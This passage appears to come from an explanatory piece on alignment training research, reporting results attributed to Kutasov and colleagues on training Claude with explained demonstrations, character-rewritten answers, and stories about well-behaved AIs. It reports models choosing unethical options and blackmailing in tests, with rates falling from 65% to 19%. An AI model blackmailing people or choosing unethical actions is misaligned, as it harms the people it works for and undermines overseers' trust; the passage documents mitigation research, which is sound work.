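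The results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations should include the reasons for disclosing the mistake. The quality of the explanation mattered a lot in their advice dataset. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character and values, the trained model still chose the unethical option in 19% of the tests. Training on documents about that statement, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.
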